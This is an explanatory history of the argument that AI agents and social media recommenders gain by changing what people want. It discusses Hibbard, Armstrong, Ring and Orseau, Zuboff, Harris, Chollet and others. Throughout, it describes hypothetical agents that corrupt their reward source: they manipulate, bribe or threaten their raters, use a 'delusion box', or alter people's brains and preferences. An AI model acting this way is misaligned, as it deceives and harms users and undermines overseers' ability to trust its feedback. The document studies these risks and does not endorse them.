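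People's present values go out of date. Ann may tire of opera even if no AI influences her. Hibbard suggested relearning people's values periodically, and warned that this might bring new risks. Three years later, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hibbard worked on this problem for an agent that learns from its past scores. If the ratings follow people's changing values, the agent again has an incentive to change people. Using people's values at a single date in every calculation removes that incentive. But the design is supposed to move that date forward from time to time, and the agent may score better by its current standard if it removes the updates from its own program.

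Hibbard's solution was to let the ratings update as people change, but to give a score of zero to any action that raises them by changing people's values. The agent checks for this by comparing how people would rate the same events under their old values and under their new ones. In the jigsaw case, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.95. Since the events are identical, the whole gain of 0.70 comes from the change in Ann and Ben, so the persuasion scores zero. Hibbard offered three versions of the test, the strictest of which forbids such a gain at any later time. The other two forbid only an average gain or a rising trend.

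The strict test would also give zero to an AI that helped Ben acquire a taste for opera at his request, if he then enjoyed opera more than he had expected. Ashton and Franklin object that people often welcome a new taste, and their objection therefore applies to the repaired design. It applies less to the 2012 rule, because under that rule present-day Ben could give a high rating to a future in which he has learned to love opera.

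### Where Hibbard got the idea

Hibbard drew on the theory of AI, comparing his problem to one that Daniel Dewey had described in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As Hibbard summarised it, Dewey argued that reinforcement learning agents will alter their surroundings to collect reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers intended. Dewey proposed instead an agent that starts out uncertain about its goal and learns it from evidence. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post, compares such an agent to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs, and recommends Dewey's paper as the main work on the subject in AI safety. Hibbard added that the same problem can arise even when the agent's goal is to satisfy human values, because humans are part of its surroundings.

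Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he revised in 2015, traced the problem further back, to 2005, when Marcus Hutter discussed an AI that manipulates or threatens the people who hand out its rewards. Hutter had devised the mathematical theory of ideal agents that Hibbard used. A threat is not preference manipulation, because someone who gives in to it still wants what they wanted before. Hibbard also found the problem in his own 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. He conceded that such machines might alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his drawings shows an AI that first earns its reward by helping someone and then operates on the person's brain so that the reward will come whether or not it helps.

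This is good evidence that Hibbard didn't need the social media critics to find the problem. He had a proposal, found that a clever enough agent could cheat it, and traced the weakness through earlier work on agents that cheat. The 2012 paper cites none of the critics discussed so far.

Hibbard had read at least one of the critics, however. In April 2012 he was debating AI risk by email with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the published exchange, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard mentions an article in which he had discussed a 2010 New York Times opinion piece by Jaron Lanier. So the critics' ideas could have reached Hibbard before his paper came out. But he mentioned Lanier as one of several experts who had seriously underestimated the risks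 of AI, which would be an odd way to treat the source of his own argument about those risks.

Four days later, Hibbard listed difficulties in turning human values into a score. One was that people's preferences vary with their experiences, and he gave the example "propaganda works" in brackets. The idea that people's preferences can be influenced was common knowledge, and almost anyone could have drawn on it as he did.

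### An agent that prefers what it can predict

The other version of the worry, that a system makes users more predictable, also has a precedent in the theory of ideal agents. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the same conference as Dewey's paper, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what various agents would do if they could tamper with their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world that can replace what the agent observes with anything the agent chooses.

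An agent that seeks reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculated that if the agent would otherwise earn an average reward of r, it will start doing this by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). For an agent that would otherwise average 0.5, that threshold is about 67%.

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence and block out the real world, which it might fail to predict. Their argument depends on how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so identifying a world with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 can take about 10 mistakes. But to use the box, the agent only needs to know that its world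 contains one. If a quarter of the probability belongs to worlds with a box, about two mistakes are enough. The agent will therefore find the box before it understands the world it was supposed to predict.

A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, is scored on how much it learns. It soon has nothing more to learn from a box that it programs itself, so it goes back to observing the world.

A recommender graded on how well it predicts clicks resembles the prediction-seeking agent. It has no delusion box, but it observes what users do, and if it can influence them, it may be able to make its observations more regular. Krueger and colleagues' hypothetical recommender would gain in this way. Ring and Orseau's agent, though, changes only its own observations, so someone still had to notice that influencing people could serve the same purpose as the box. Rushkoff's cover line about predictable responses,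 which also appeared in 2011, was about people but gave no mechanism. Ring and Orseau explained why a prediction-seeking agent would choose a simpler world, but few readers of Pariser are likely to have seen their paper.

### Leading questions, fanatics and yes-men

Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote with Gorman about the video recommender that has data on its users' weaknesses, was working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2015. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) showed that an agent that learns its values by asking people may have a reason to influence their answers.

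In his deliberately silly example, an agent is evenly split between thinking it ought to bake cakes and thinking it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It could ask its programmer which is right, and it predicts that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up something to hear the answer "cake".

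Armstrong listed ways in which a capable agent might steer the replies. It could choose whom to ask, question people when they were tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. His first remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later equal the probability it gives that set now. An agent that already knows it would hear "cake" must then believe in cake already, so it loses nothing by asking. Because it wasn't clear how to build such an agent, Armstrong also described one that adds a correction to its score whenever its values change, which makes it indifferent to the change.

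This is closely related to preference manipulation, but it changes the agent's own values, and the people the agent questions may want the same things afterwards. A leading question is more like the false predictions in Adomavicius and colleagues' experiments, which changed the ratings people gave without clearly changing what they enjoyed.

Armstrong wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally addressed the problem before, and he didn't cite Hibbard. Yet both men built on Dewey's paper, and both thanked Luke Muehlhauser. Hibbard soon cited Armstrong, in the November 2015 edition of his book. If two people in so small a field could publish related arguments without the later one citing the earlier, the lack of citations between safety writers and social media critics is even weaker evidence that neither group had heard of the other's ideas.

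Armstrong states the incentive claim in a blog post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. The post is undated, so we can't use it to settle who was first. He observes that drugs, brain surgery or "extreme propaganda" can give people almost any set of values. If an AI is tasked with satisfying human preferences and can influence them, he argues, we should expect it to change the humans. It would score best by turning them into people who want whatever it can most easily provide.

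He suggested a way to catch this, based on the fact that utility scales are arbitrary. Suppose an AI gets points for opera if Ann wants opera and points for jigsaws if she wants jigsaws. If the AI can't affect what she wants, multiplying all the jigsaw points by ten doesn't change how it treats an Ann who loves opera. If it can affect what she wants, the same change could lead it to turn her into a jigsaw fanatic instead of an opera fanatic. Behaviour that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale would be a sign of manipulation.

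Armstrong then found a flaw in his own test. The AI might turn Ann into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests, rather than a fanatic. A yes-man would suit the AI on either scale, so changing the scale would reveal nothing. The equivalent for a feed would be a user who clicks on whatever it shows and is therefore easy to satisfy and predict.

Hibbard says that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Armstrong's institute, discusses the corruption of an AI's source of reward in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "perverse instantiation". The book was a bestseller, so many people who would never have read a conference paper by Hibbard could now learn of the idea that an AI might meet its goal in an unwelcome way.

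### The first mentions of feeds

Neither Hibbard's 2012 and 2015 papers nor Armstrong's paper and post mention recommenders, advertising or social media. Their examples are brain surgery, drugs, cakes and rats that press levers to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Hibbard's book, however, opens with an imaginary corporation called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion that they chat with, ask for the news and use to order food. The companions all connect to one central AI, which learns who influences whom and can predict which ideas and products will "go viral". Its model of society is too complicated for anyone to understand, so the chief executive gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits.

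Hibbard suggests that the AI might then encourage people to become addicted to it, create social pressure on those who don't use it, and start a public movement against the regulation of AI. He stresses that the chief executive doesn't have to intend any of this. Addiction to a companion, like the phone-checking habit in Harris's essay, is a new want that a company profits from, so the story contains the influence and payoff claims. In Hibbard's story, though, an optimiser finds the strategy without human help.

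Omniscience describes a future AI far more capable than anything in use in 2015. Hibbard contrasts it with existing systems, such as Google's self-driving car, whose models of the world were too simple to include a way of manipulating humanity. He expected companions like these within about 15 years.

When Hibbard turns to the present, in a chapter on politics, he says that using digital data to manipulate people is already creating ethical problems, and that organisations benefit from it. He cites two New York Times articles from the summer of 2014, one of them about Facebook's experiment on its users' moods. The public quarrel over that experiment was a common source for recommender critics and AI safety writers two years before the election, at least for the fact that a platform had deliberately influenced its users. It can't have been the source of Hibbard's incentive claim, which he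 had published in 2012. His book's long reference list doesn't include Pariser, Lanier, Rushkoff or Harris.

Other researchers with links to AI safety mentioned feeds without seeing a threat in them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Evans and his colleagues start by asking which posts or photos a user should see, and give social networks that choose stories and advertisements as an example of software that learns preferences. They cite a textbook on recommender systems for background, so they were drawing on the engineers' literature rather than the critics'.

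AI safety writers worried that software would misread people. A program that counts choices would classify someone who smokes every day as wanting to smoke, even if that person wishes to quit. Evans and colleagues modelled this kind of temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30.

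They applied the model to someone who walks through a small town three times, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the second trip, the one to the café, this person took a long way round, apparently to avoid passing a doughnut shop. The model took this detour into account and gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, whereas a simple count of visits would suggest that they prefer doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

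In this work the walker's preferences stay the same, and the program only estimates them. Evans and colleagues hoped that better inference would let people safely delegate some choices, including what they see on social networks. Their outlook is much closer to Pattie Maes's than to Lanier's. Their paper appeared within weeks of the revised edition of Hibbard's book, so by the end of 2015 work connected with AI safety included both the argument about changing people and the example of the social media feed, though in different publications.

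### Hibbard's note of 2019

In October 2019 Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control that also warns about social media. Within days Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared the book with his own 2012 paper and wrote that his ideas were "very similar" to Russell's. The 2012 paper had won a prize from the Singularity Institute for the best safety paper at its conference, but people had since largely forgotten it, and Hibbard saw Russell's agreement as a form of vindication.

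Most of the similarities Hibbard lists concern the general design. Both men want a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, doesn't know at first what they are, and learns about them by observing people. Both imagine a separate model of each person on Earth. Russell suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer, and Hibbard's agent shows simulated people an interactive version. Hibbard admits that his paper's failure to refer to research on inverse reinforcement learning, the method of working out someone's goals from their behaviour, was a weakness. Russell had helped to found that field.

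Hibbard doesn't say that Russell borrowed from him or had read the paper. The similarities would be poor evidence of borrowing, because both men started from the same standard picture of an agent that maximises a score, and Hibbard's paper cites the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig.

He also doesn't claim priority on preference manipulation, the point that matters most here. He says he wholeheartedly agrees with Russell's warning against using AI to engineer people's preferences, but he refers to his "recent writings and talks" rather than to the 2012 passage about an agent motivated to modify people. Russell's warning concerns the temptation for humans to use a powerful tool to reshape what others want, whereas the 2012 passage was about an agent that would do so because of how its designers had set its score. The note doesn't mention social media, so it gives no sign that he thought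 of recommenders as a case of the problem he had described seven years earlier.

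## The scandals of 2016–2018 as a common source

By the end of 2015, Pariser had described readers who change and then click more, and Hibbard had argued that an AI scored on people's satisfaction would score higher by changing them. From 2016 to 2018, newspapers and television covered a series of social media scandals that anyone working on AI would have found hard to miss. The table lists the main stories and public warnings in chronological order, with the claims in each.

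| Date | Story or warning | Who or what influences people | Claims carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Shoshana Zuboff's essay on Google | Companies that sell predictions | Influence and payoff (for behaviour), platform |
| August 2016 | Guardian report on political clickbait | Website owners | Platform (harm only) |
| From November 2016 | Fake news and the US election | Website owners, Russian propagandists | Influence (on opinions), platform (harm only) |
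| April 2017 | Tristan Harris on television and at TED | Designers | Influence and payoff (for habits), platform |
| April 2017 | Guillaume Chaslot's group on the French election | YouTube's recommender | Platform (what it promotes) |
| September 2017 | Zeynep Tufekci's TED talk | Powerful people using AI | Influence, platform |
| November 2017 | Harris's lecture at Stanford | The AI behind the feed | All four, the incentive claim loosely |
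| February 2018 | Guardian report on Chaslot's findings | YouTube's recommender | Platform (what it promotes) |
| March 2018 | Tufekci's New York Times essay | YouTube's recommender | Influence, payoff, platform |
| March 2018 | Cambridge Analytica | Political consultants | Influence (on votes), platform (harm only) |
| March 2018 | François Chollet's warning about Facebook | Whoever controls the feed | Influence, a variant of the incentive claim |

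### Zuboff and the sale of predictions

Zuboff's essay *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism* came out in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper, on 3 March 2016, eight months before the election. Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, had been writing for the paper since 2013, as Lucas records in New Left Review. Zuboff (2016) argued that Google's success comes from predicting what people will do. Google had once treated its records of users' searches as waste, but after the dot-com crash of 2001 it began using them to match advertisements to people. Zuboff calls these predictions "prediction products", which Google sells in a market for future behaviour. More accurate predictions carry less risk for buyers, so Google sells more of them.

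She thought the buyers also wanted to influence behaviour. In one of her examples, a car insurer that tracks a driver could raise the premium on the spot or lock the engine. Another example is close to the payoff claim. The head of Under Armour, a sportswear company that was putting sensors into its products, said that "making people better athletes makes them need more of our gear".

A company that sells predictions can make them more accurate by getting people to do what it predicted. *Surveil and Predict*, a review of Zuboff's 2019 book in La Vie des idées, summarizes her argument as "the surest way to predict the future is to create it". The reviewer mentions Pokémon Go, a phone game that encourages players to visit particular places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the game's owner tells a café to expect 20 players today when only 10 would have come. If the owner then puts a rare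 creature by the door and 10 more turn up, the prediction comes true. The extra visitors may not like coffee any more than before. Like Lanier's borrowers, who took out loans to get a better rating from a credit-scoring program, they have changed what they do but not necessarily what they want.

This is the predictability version of the worry, with a company in place of the software. In a January article, Zuboff (2019) called economics the puppet master and technology the puppet. The incentive claim doesn't require anyone at the company to think of the strategy, because software graded on accuracy might find it on its own.

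Zuboff's 2016 essay promised a book early the next year, but the book didn't appear until 2019, so dating her argument from the book puts its start three years late. Krueger and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a recommender that gains by making people predictable. That idea could have come from Zuboff or from Ring and Orseau's 2011 prediction-seeking agent.

### People who used Facebook for money or votes

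In August 2016 the Guardian reported that Veles, a Macedonian town of 44,000 people, was home to dozens of pro-Trump news sites. Benton's *The Facebook Election Machine*, a digest of the coverage, gives the newspaper's count as more than 150 domains. The sites got their readers from Facebook and made their money from advertisements. Before the vote, Tait's *How Facebook's algorithm could influence the US election result* described two Canadian teenagers who had earned as much as $900 from a single article on their hoax website. News reports gave larger sums after Trump won. In October 2017 PolitiFact reported that two Americans said they had made up to $40,000 a month from a fake news site before the election, and that a recent graduate claimed more than $1,000 an hour.

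Benton's digest describes political pages of this kind as an expression of "the incentives coded into" Facebook's algorithm. The word "incentives" could mislead someone looking for the incentive claim, because the incentive here belongs to the publishers, who noticed which headlines Facebook spread and wrote more of them. They were also serving readers who already wanted news about Trump. These stories made a strong case that a ranking algorithm could harm politics, but they gave no reason to think that the algorithm gained by changing what anyone wanted.

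The Cambridge Analytica scandal has even less to do with recommenders. In March 2018 reporters revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had improperly obtained data on 50 million Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted that his company had known about it since 2015, according to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018). People feared that consultants could use the data to find out what would persuade each voter. Barack Obama's campaigns had pioneered this kind of targeting, and Lucas notes that some of their data scientists later worked for the other side.

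The consultants would have done their job if they had persuaded 1,000 people to change their vote, even if none of those people ever opened Facebook again. Changing people improves a recommender's results, however, only if they then click, watch or return more often. The remedies also differ, because Facebook could stop a consultancy by cutting off its access to data, but Facebook's own ranking software would go on learning from every click.

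Cambridge Analytica was already known before the scandal broke in March 2018. In a Stanford lecture on 1 November, *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, Harris (2017) told students that Trump's campaign had used the company to build personal profiles of what would persuade people. A text that mentions Cambridge Analytica therefore wasn't necessarily written after the scandal.

### What YouTube recommended

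The stories about YouTube's recommender began with Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI who had worked on it. After he left, he wrote a program that searches for a phrase, follows the videos YouTube suggests next, and records where they lead. By 3 April 2017 his results had reached AI researchers. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), the website of a research project at Utrecht University, reported his finding that after a video on climate change, 70% of the recommended videos called it a hoax. On the question of whether the earth is flat, 90% of the recommended videos said it was. The post's explanation was that YouTube aims to increase watch time, and conspiracy videos apparently do that better than accurate ones.

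Later that month, MediaShift (2017) republished a study of the French presidential election by AlgoTransparency, the group Chaslot led. Every day from 27 March to 10 April, a script searched for each of the 11 candidates and followed YouTube's top three recommendations six times. This found 1,542 different videos. Three candidates accounted for nearly 60% of the candidate names in the titles: Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, and François Asselineau, who had less than 1% support in the polls. The group asked whether measures like watch time favour populists, but didn't claim to have shown that they do.

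On 2 February 2018 the Guardian published an analysis of about 8,000 videos that Chaslot had collected before the American election, half by starting from a search for "Trump" and half from a search for "Clinton". The recommended videos were about six times as likely to be hostile to Clinton as to Trump, whichever name the search began with. The program that collected them had no viewing history and no tastes that YouTube could change, so the analysis, like the later audits of X, measured what the platform promotes but could not show that viewers came to want more of it.

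Chaslot also had an argument much closer to preference manipulation, and other critics were repeating it by 2019. If a video convinces someone that the rest of the media is lying, they may give up their other sources of news and spend the time on YouTube. A long-horizon recommender would therefore have an incentive to convince people, while a myopic one isn't rewarded for those extra hours, though it may still promote such videos because they hold attention. Chaslot could have worked this out from his training and his time at YouTube, without help from AI safety writers. The argument's weak point is its claim that convincing people increases watch time. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, denied in 2019 that extreme videos bring in more watch time than other kinds, and outsiders didn't have the data to check.

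The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's criticism made YouTube's recommendations famous. During the 2016 campaign, she had noticed that whatever political videos she looked for, YouTube suggested something more extreme. Her New York Times essay of 10 March 2018 compares the site to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food. In the passage quoted in CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018), she writes that "over time, our tastes adjust" and people ask for more of it, which the restaurant "dutifully" provides. This clearly expresses the influence and payoff claims. But the restaurant doesn't have to plan any of this, because it can serve whatever sells best today and find that customers want something sweeter tomorrow. Similarly, in the version of the invented news app where outrage started at 11%, a myopic recommender changed the user by accident.

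Tufekci did credit the software with learning something. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, quotes her view that the algorithm "seems to have concluded" that people are drawn to more extreme content than they started with. On this account, it has learned about a weakness people already have. The incentive claim would require it to learn that people with a stronger taste for extreme videos are worth more, and that it can strengthen that taste. Morris also calls her test unscientific, and two days after the essay Tufekci wrote on Twitter that the problem needed large-scale, systematic research.

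The agreement between the YouTube stories is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks. Morris cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from February 2018 that reached similar conclusions, but the Journal had relied on a former YouTube engineer, almost certainly Chaslot, so it was hardly a separate discovery from the Guardian's. In September 2018 the research institute Data & Society put more blame on people than on software, describing what CJR's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) calls a deliberate attempt to radicalise viewers.

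Two details in this coverage could help show where a later writer got the story. The first is a mistake about who came first. An article excerpted in MediaWell's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* says that Tufekci proposed the theory in the New York Times and that Chaslot later corroborated it, but the dates in the article's links show that the Guardian's report on Chaslot appeared five weeks before Tufekci's piece. The second is a figure Chaslot gave on 25 February 2018, when he wrote that the algorithm he had worked on had recommended videos by Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, more than 15 billion times. Harris repeated this figure in a July 2019 interview with Kent Bye, which Bye published as *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*. If an AI safety writer gives the same figure, it almost certainly came from Chaslot, perhaps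 through Harris or a newspaper.

### What the news could and could not supply

These stories could have given both groups a vivid example and a reason to write urgently. They could also have supplied the platform claim, which hardly anyone outside the companies could investigate alone. In 2015 Evans and colleagues mentioned social media feeds only as software that learns what people like. After 2016 someone with the same training would have been much more likely to see the feed as a danger.

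The scandals can't be the source of ideas that were already in print. Hibbard published his argument in 2012, and Ring and Orseau described their prediction-seeking agent in 2011. Pariser's "you loop" and Zuboff's market in predictions also came before the scandals. Most of the coverage didn't include the incentive claim either. A reader of the reports on Veles and Cambridge Analytica would have learned that people can use a platform to manipulate others, but not that the platform's software might learn to do so.

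A scandal can still lead someone to apply an old argument to a new case. If that happened, the first texts to describe a real feed's incentive to manipulate preferences should have appeared soon after the scandals and mentioned them. At least two public warnings fit this description, one by a social media critic and one by an AI engineer.

### Harris's runaway AI

Tristan Harris had left Google and was campaigning for products that respect people's time. The Atlantic had already profiled him by January 2017, and in April he appeared in "Brain Hacking", a report on the CBS programme 60 Minutes. That month he also discussed persuasive technology on Sam Harris' podcast episode *What is Technology Doing to Us?* (2017). In his TED talk the same month, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day* (2017), Tristan Harris accused companies of preying on people's psychology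 for profit. He opened by asking the audience to imagine a control room where a hundred people turn little dials that shape the thoughts of a billion others. As in his 2016 essay, he attributed this influence to designers.

By the Stanford lecture that November, Harris was describing a control room run by an AI, which chooses from millions of videos or posts to keep someone on the screen. He compared it to the programs that had beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and said it plays against the user's mind "20 steps ahead". He then brought up the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from AI safety in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He told the students that people working on AI safety were trying to prevent something like this, but that "this basically already happened", because companies had built a runaway AI and called it a news feed.

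Here a recommender critic openly borrowed from AI safety, four months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He mainly borrowed the picture of a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal, which he had partly reached by himself. He told the students about Apture, a start-up he had founded to help people learn. Its customers, such as The Economist, cared about how long readers stayed on their websites, so in practice his company worked on keeping them there. The occasion was that day's testimony to Congress by Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the election, which he mentioned repeatedly.

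His chess comparison comes close to the incentive claim. A chess program will give up a piece now to win later, much as the long-horizon news app accepts fewer clicks for its first 20 displays. But he doesn't explain how changing a user's mind would improve the feed's results, and most of his examples are of software that predicts the next click. He also mixes in political advertisers, people with their own goals, who test 60,000 versions of a message. "20 steps ahead" probably exaggerates what feeds could do in 2017, since Carroll and colleagues still described myopic systems as traditional five years later.

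A less dramatic passage in the same lecture makes the better argument. Harris says that when apps such as Instagram and Twitter displayed follower counts, users wanted more followers and came back every day to check. He compares the products to organisms that evolve whatever captures attention, and argues that features like this have led people to value fame more highly. The product changes what people want, the change brings them back, and competition preserves the feature, even though its designers may have meant only to be helpful. This is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested in 2020. Harris's evidence is thin, just a survey he half remembered from a book by David Brooks, in which fame had risen from 18th to first on a list of values. The selection he describes also comes from competition between companies, so he gives no reason to expect the same of a single recommender.

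Few people would have heard this version of his argument. On 4 February 2018 Harris and other former technology workers launched the Center for Humane Technology. Its first campaign, with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, was about addiction (*Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology*, 2018). Harris did tell the New York Times that Google and Facebook were pointing the world's largest supercomputers "at people's brains, at children", in a remark that Common Dreams (2018) reprinted. But a reader could take this as a complaint about addictive products without learning anything about how an optimiser might change people.

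The Cambridge Analytica scandal then brought Harris a larger audience. In a podcast recorded afterwards, Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, the host says that the scandal and the reports about Russia had made the subject far better known than a year earlier. Harris repeated the chess comparison there, and by July 2019 he was telling Bye that the algorithms behind YouTube and Facebook were already "runaway rogue AIs". He had been using AI safety ideas since before the scandal, although these interviews alone could suggest that he took them up afterwards.

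### Chollet's loop

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, posted his warning on Twitter around 21 March 2018, while the Cambridge Analytica scandal was in the news. It spread quickly, and the next day a reader using the name Morlock Elloi copied it to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience* (2018). Chollet observed that Facebook can both measure what people do and control what they see. A company with both powers can set up a reinforcement learning loop, watching its targets and adjusting the information they receive until they express the opinions it wants.

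Chollet treats the user as part of the environment that a learning program acts on, more clearly than Harris does. The invented news app changes its user only to get more clicks, whereas Chollet's program would get a point for each person who adopts the chosen opinion. Changing people is the goal itself, so somebody has to choose it, and the argument doesn't depend on the payoff claim. Replacing the opinions with clicks would give the incentive claim, but Chollet was warning about deliberate control. In this he was closer to Tufekci, who had said in her 2017 TED talk, *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, that people should most fear how those in power would use AI to control and manipulate them, rather than the machines themselves.

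In the posts from the thread that Nautilus quotes, Chollet says that Facebook is "neck-deep in an election manipulation scandal" and points to its experiments on mood and opinion. The news explains why he wrote about Facebook that week. It doesn't explain the loop, a standard idea in reinforcement learning that neither scandal involved. He could have reached it without reading Hibbard or any other AI safety writer, though he knew about the fear of superintelligence, because he contrasted his own worry with it. In the essay that followed, *What worries me about AI*, he wrote that "current technology may well suffice" for mass political manipulation, a passage that Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) quotes.

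Chollet insisted that almost none of this applied to his own employer, Google. When the journalist Glenn Greenwald shared the thread and added that Google was also a major user of opaque AI, Chollet called the comparison lazy. Yet Google owns YouTube, and Tufekci's essay had appeared less than two weeks earlier. Chollet's loop requires only a company that can see how people respond and choose what they see next, and both YouTube and Facebook can do this.

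## Reading the citations of the first papers to join the two lines of thought

Academic authors have to list their sources, unlike Harris, who was lecturing to students, and Chollet, who was posting on Twitter. Three early academic papers applied the incentive claim, or something very close to it, to a kind of recommender in real use. Researchers at Oxford wrote the first in January 2017, and a team at Bristol published the second in September 2018. AI safety researchers in Montreal and at DeepMind presented a short version of the third at a workshop in May 2019 and released the full paper in September 2020.

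To look for borrowing, one can sort each paper's references by origin: AI safety, criticism of platforms, news reports, and the technical literature on machine learning. The sentence around each reference also matters, because an author may cite a book as the source of an argument, as an illustration, or as something to disagree with. The last step is to look for earlier works that make nearly the same argument but aren't cited. The paper's authors either hadn't come across these works or had absorbed their ideas without citing them.

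### How much a citation is worth

Reference lists are poor records of influence. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) studied the content of articles in biogeography, the science of where species live, and found that biogeographers left most influences uncited. They regularly cited some types of influential articles but not others, and they drew extensively on rarely cited work.

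Citations can miss the influence of famous ideas, because once everybody knows a discovery, people mention it without giving a reference. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) reports that for influential discoveries, such mentions outnumber formal citations, regardless of discipline. By 2017, anyone could use the phrase "filter bubble" without having opened Pariser's book.

Citing a news story can be weak evidence that a paper got its idea from the news, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 papers warn about feeds, and half got the idea from news coverage while the other half reached it separately. In the first group, 80% cite a news story. In the second, 50% still do, since a famous scandal makes a good opening example. That gives 80 + 50 = 130 papers with a news citation, of which 80, or about 62%, got the idea from the news. Someone who began with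 even odds should therefore move only from 50% to 62% on finding the citation.

A missing news citation is somewhat more informative. Of the 20 + 50 = 70 papers without one, 20 (29%) got the idea from the news. But if machine learning authors cite their influences as rarely as biogeographers do, 80% is much too high an estimate of how many papers that got the idea from the news cite it. If the share is 55%, finding a news citation raises the probability that a paper got the idea from the news to 52%, and finding none lowers it to 47%.

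Several news citations in one paper aren't independent pieces of evidence, since an author who cites one story about an election tends to cite three or four. A strange detail is much stronger evidence of borrowing. If one borrower in ten would repeat a particular mistake, but only one independent author in a thousand would make it, finding the mistake raises the probability of borrowing from 50% to 99%.

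### A feed that plays its users like a game

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) calls the software behind a social media feed a "curator algorithm" and describes it in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is what is on the user's screen plus an estimate of the user's state of mind, which the software can only partly observe. An action is a choice of content to show. The reward, which may be delayed, is the network's profit or a stand-in such as the user's daily time on the site. The software adjusts its strategy to increase its long-run reward.

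This is a long-horizon recommender whose state includes the user's mind, so changing the user's mind is one of its possible moves. Pariser's account of the "you loop" lacked this step. Albanie and colleagues expected such software to find moves its makers hadn't thought of, because game-playing programs already did. Google's AlphaGo won at Go partly with moves that people found strange, and a program that learned an old Atari boxing game found that it could guarantee a win by trapping its opponent in a corner. They suggest that a system seeking profit might find similar weak spots in people.

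They sort manipulation into three orders, using the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. Asking customers to buy another is first-order manipulation because it is direct and open. Advertisements that show happy drinkers are second-order because they work indirectly, but their purpose is obvious. Free salted snacks are third-order because they work indirectly and most customers won't realize why they are thirsty. The scale measures how well the owner hides the method, not whether customers' wants change. An advertisement may create a desire just as the snacks create thirst.

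In their online version, a simple system advertises an energy drink to a student who is up late before an exam. A more capable system might choose content that tires the student out, or gradually disrupt their sleep, so that they need the drink more often. To sell memberships of a dating site, it might encourage some of a group of friends to talk in a way that excludes one of them, since a lonely person responds better to the advertisement. The dating example contains the influence, payoff and incentive claims, and Albanie and colleagues add that the company running the network might not intend any of it. They wrote this ten months before Harris's Stanford lecture and fourteen months before Chollet's thread.

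The paper has no experiment. If a post leads to a sale by making a user lonely, the sale comes long after the post, and reinforcement learning handles long delays badly. Albanie and colleagues say that such manipulation was feasible with the technology of the day, but they don't claim that platforms were already doing it. They describe existing feeds as early attempts and warn about the next generation.

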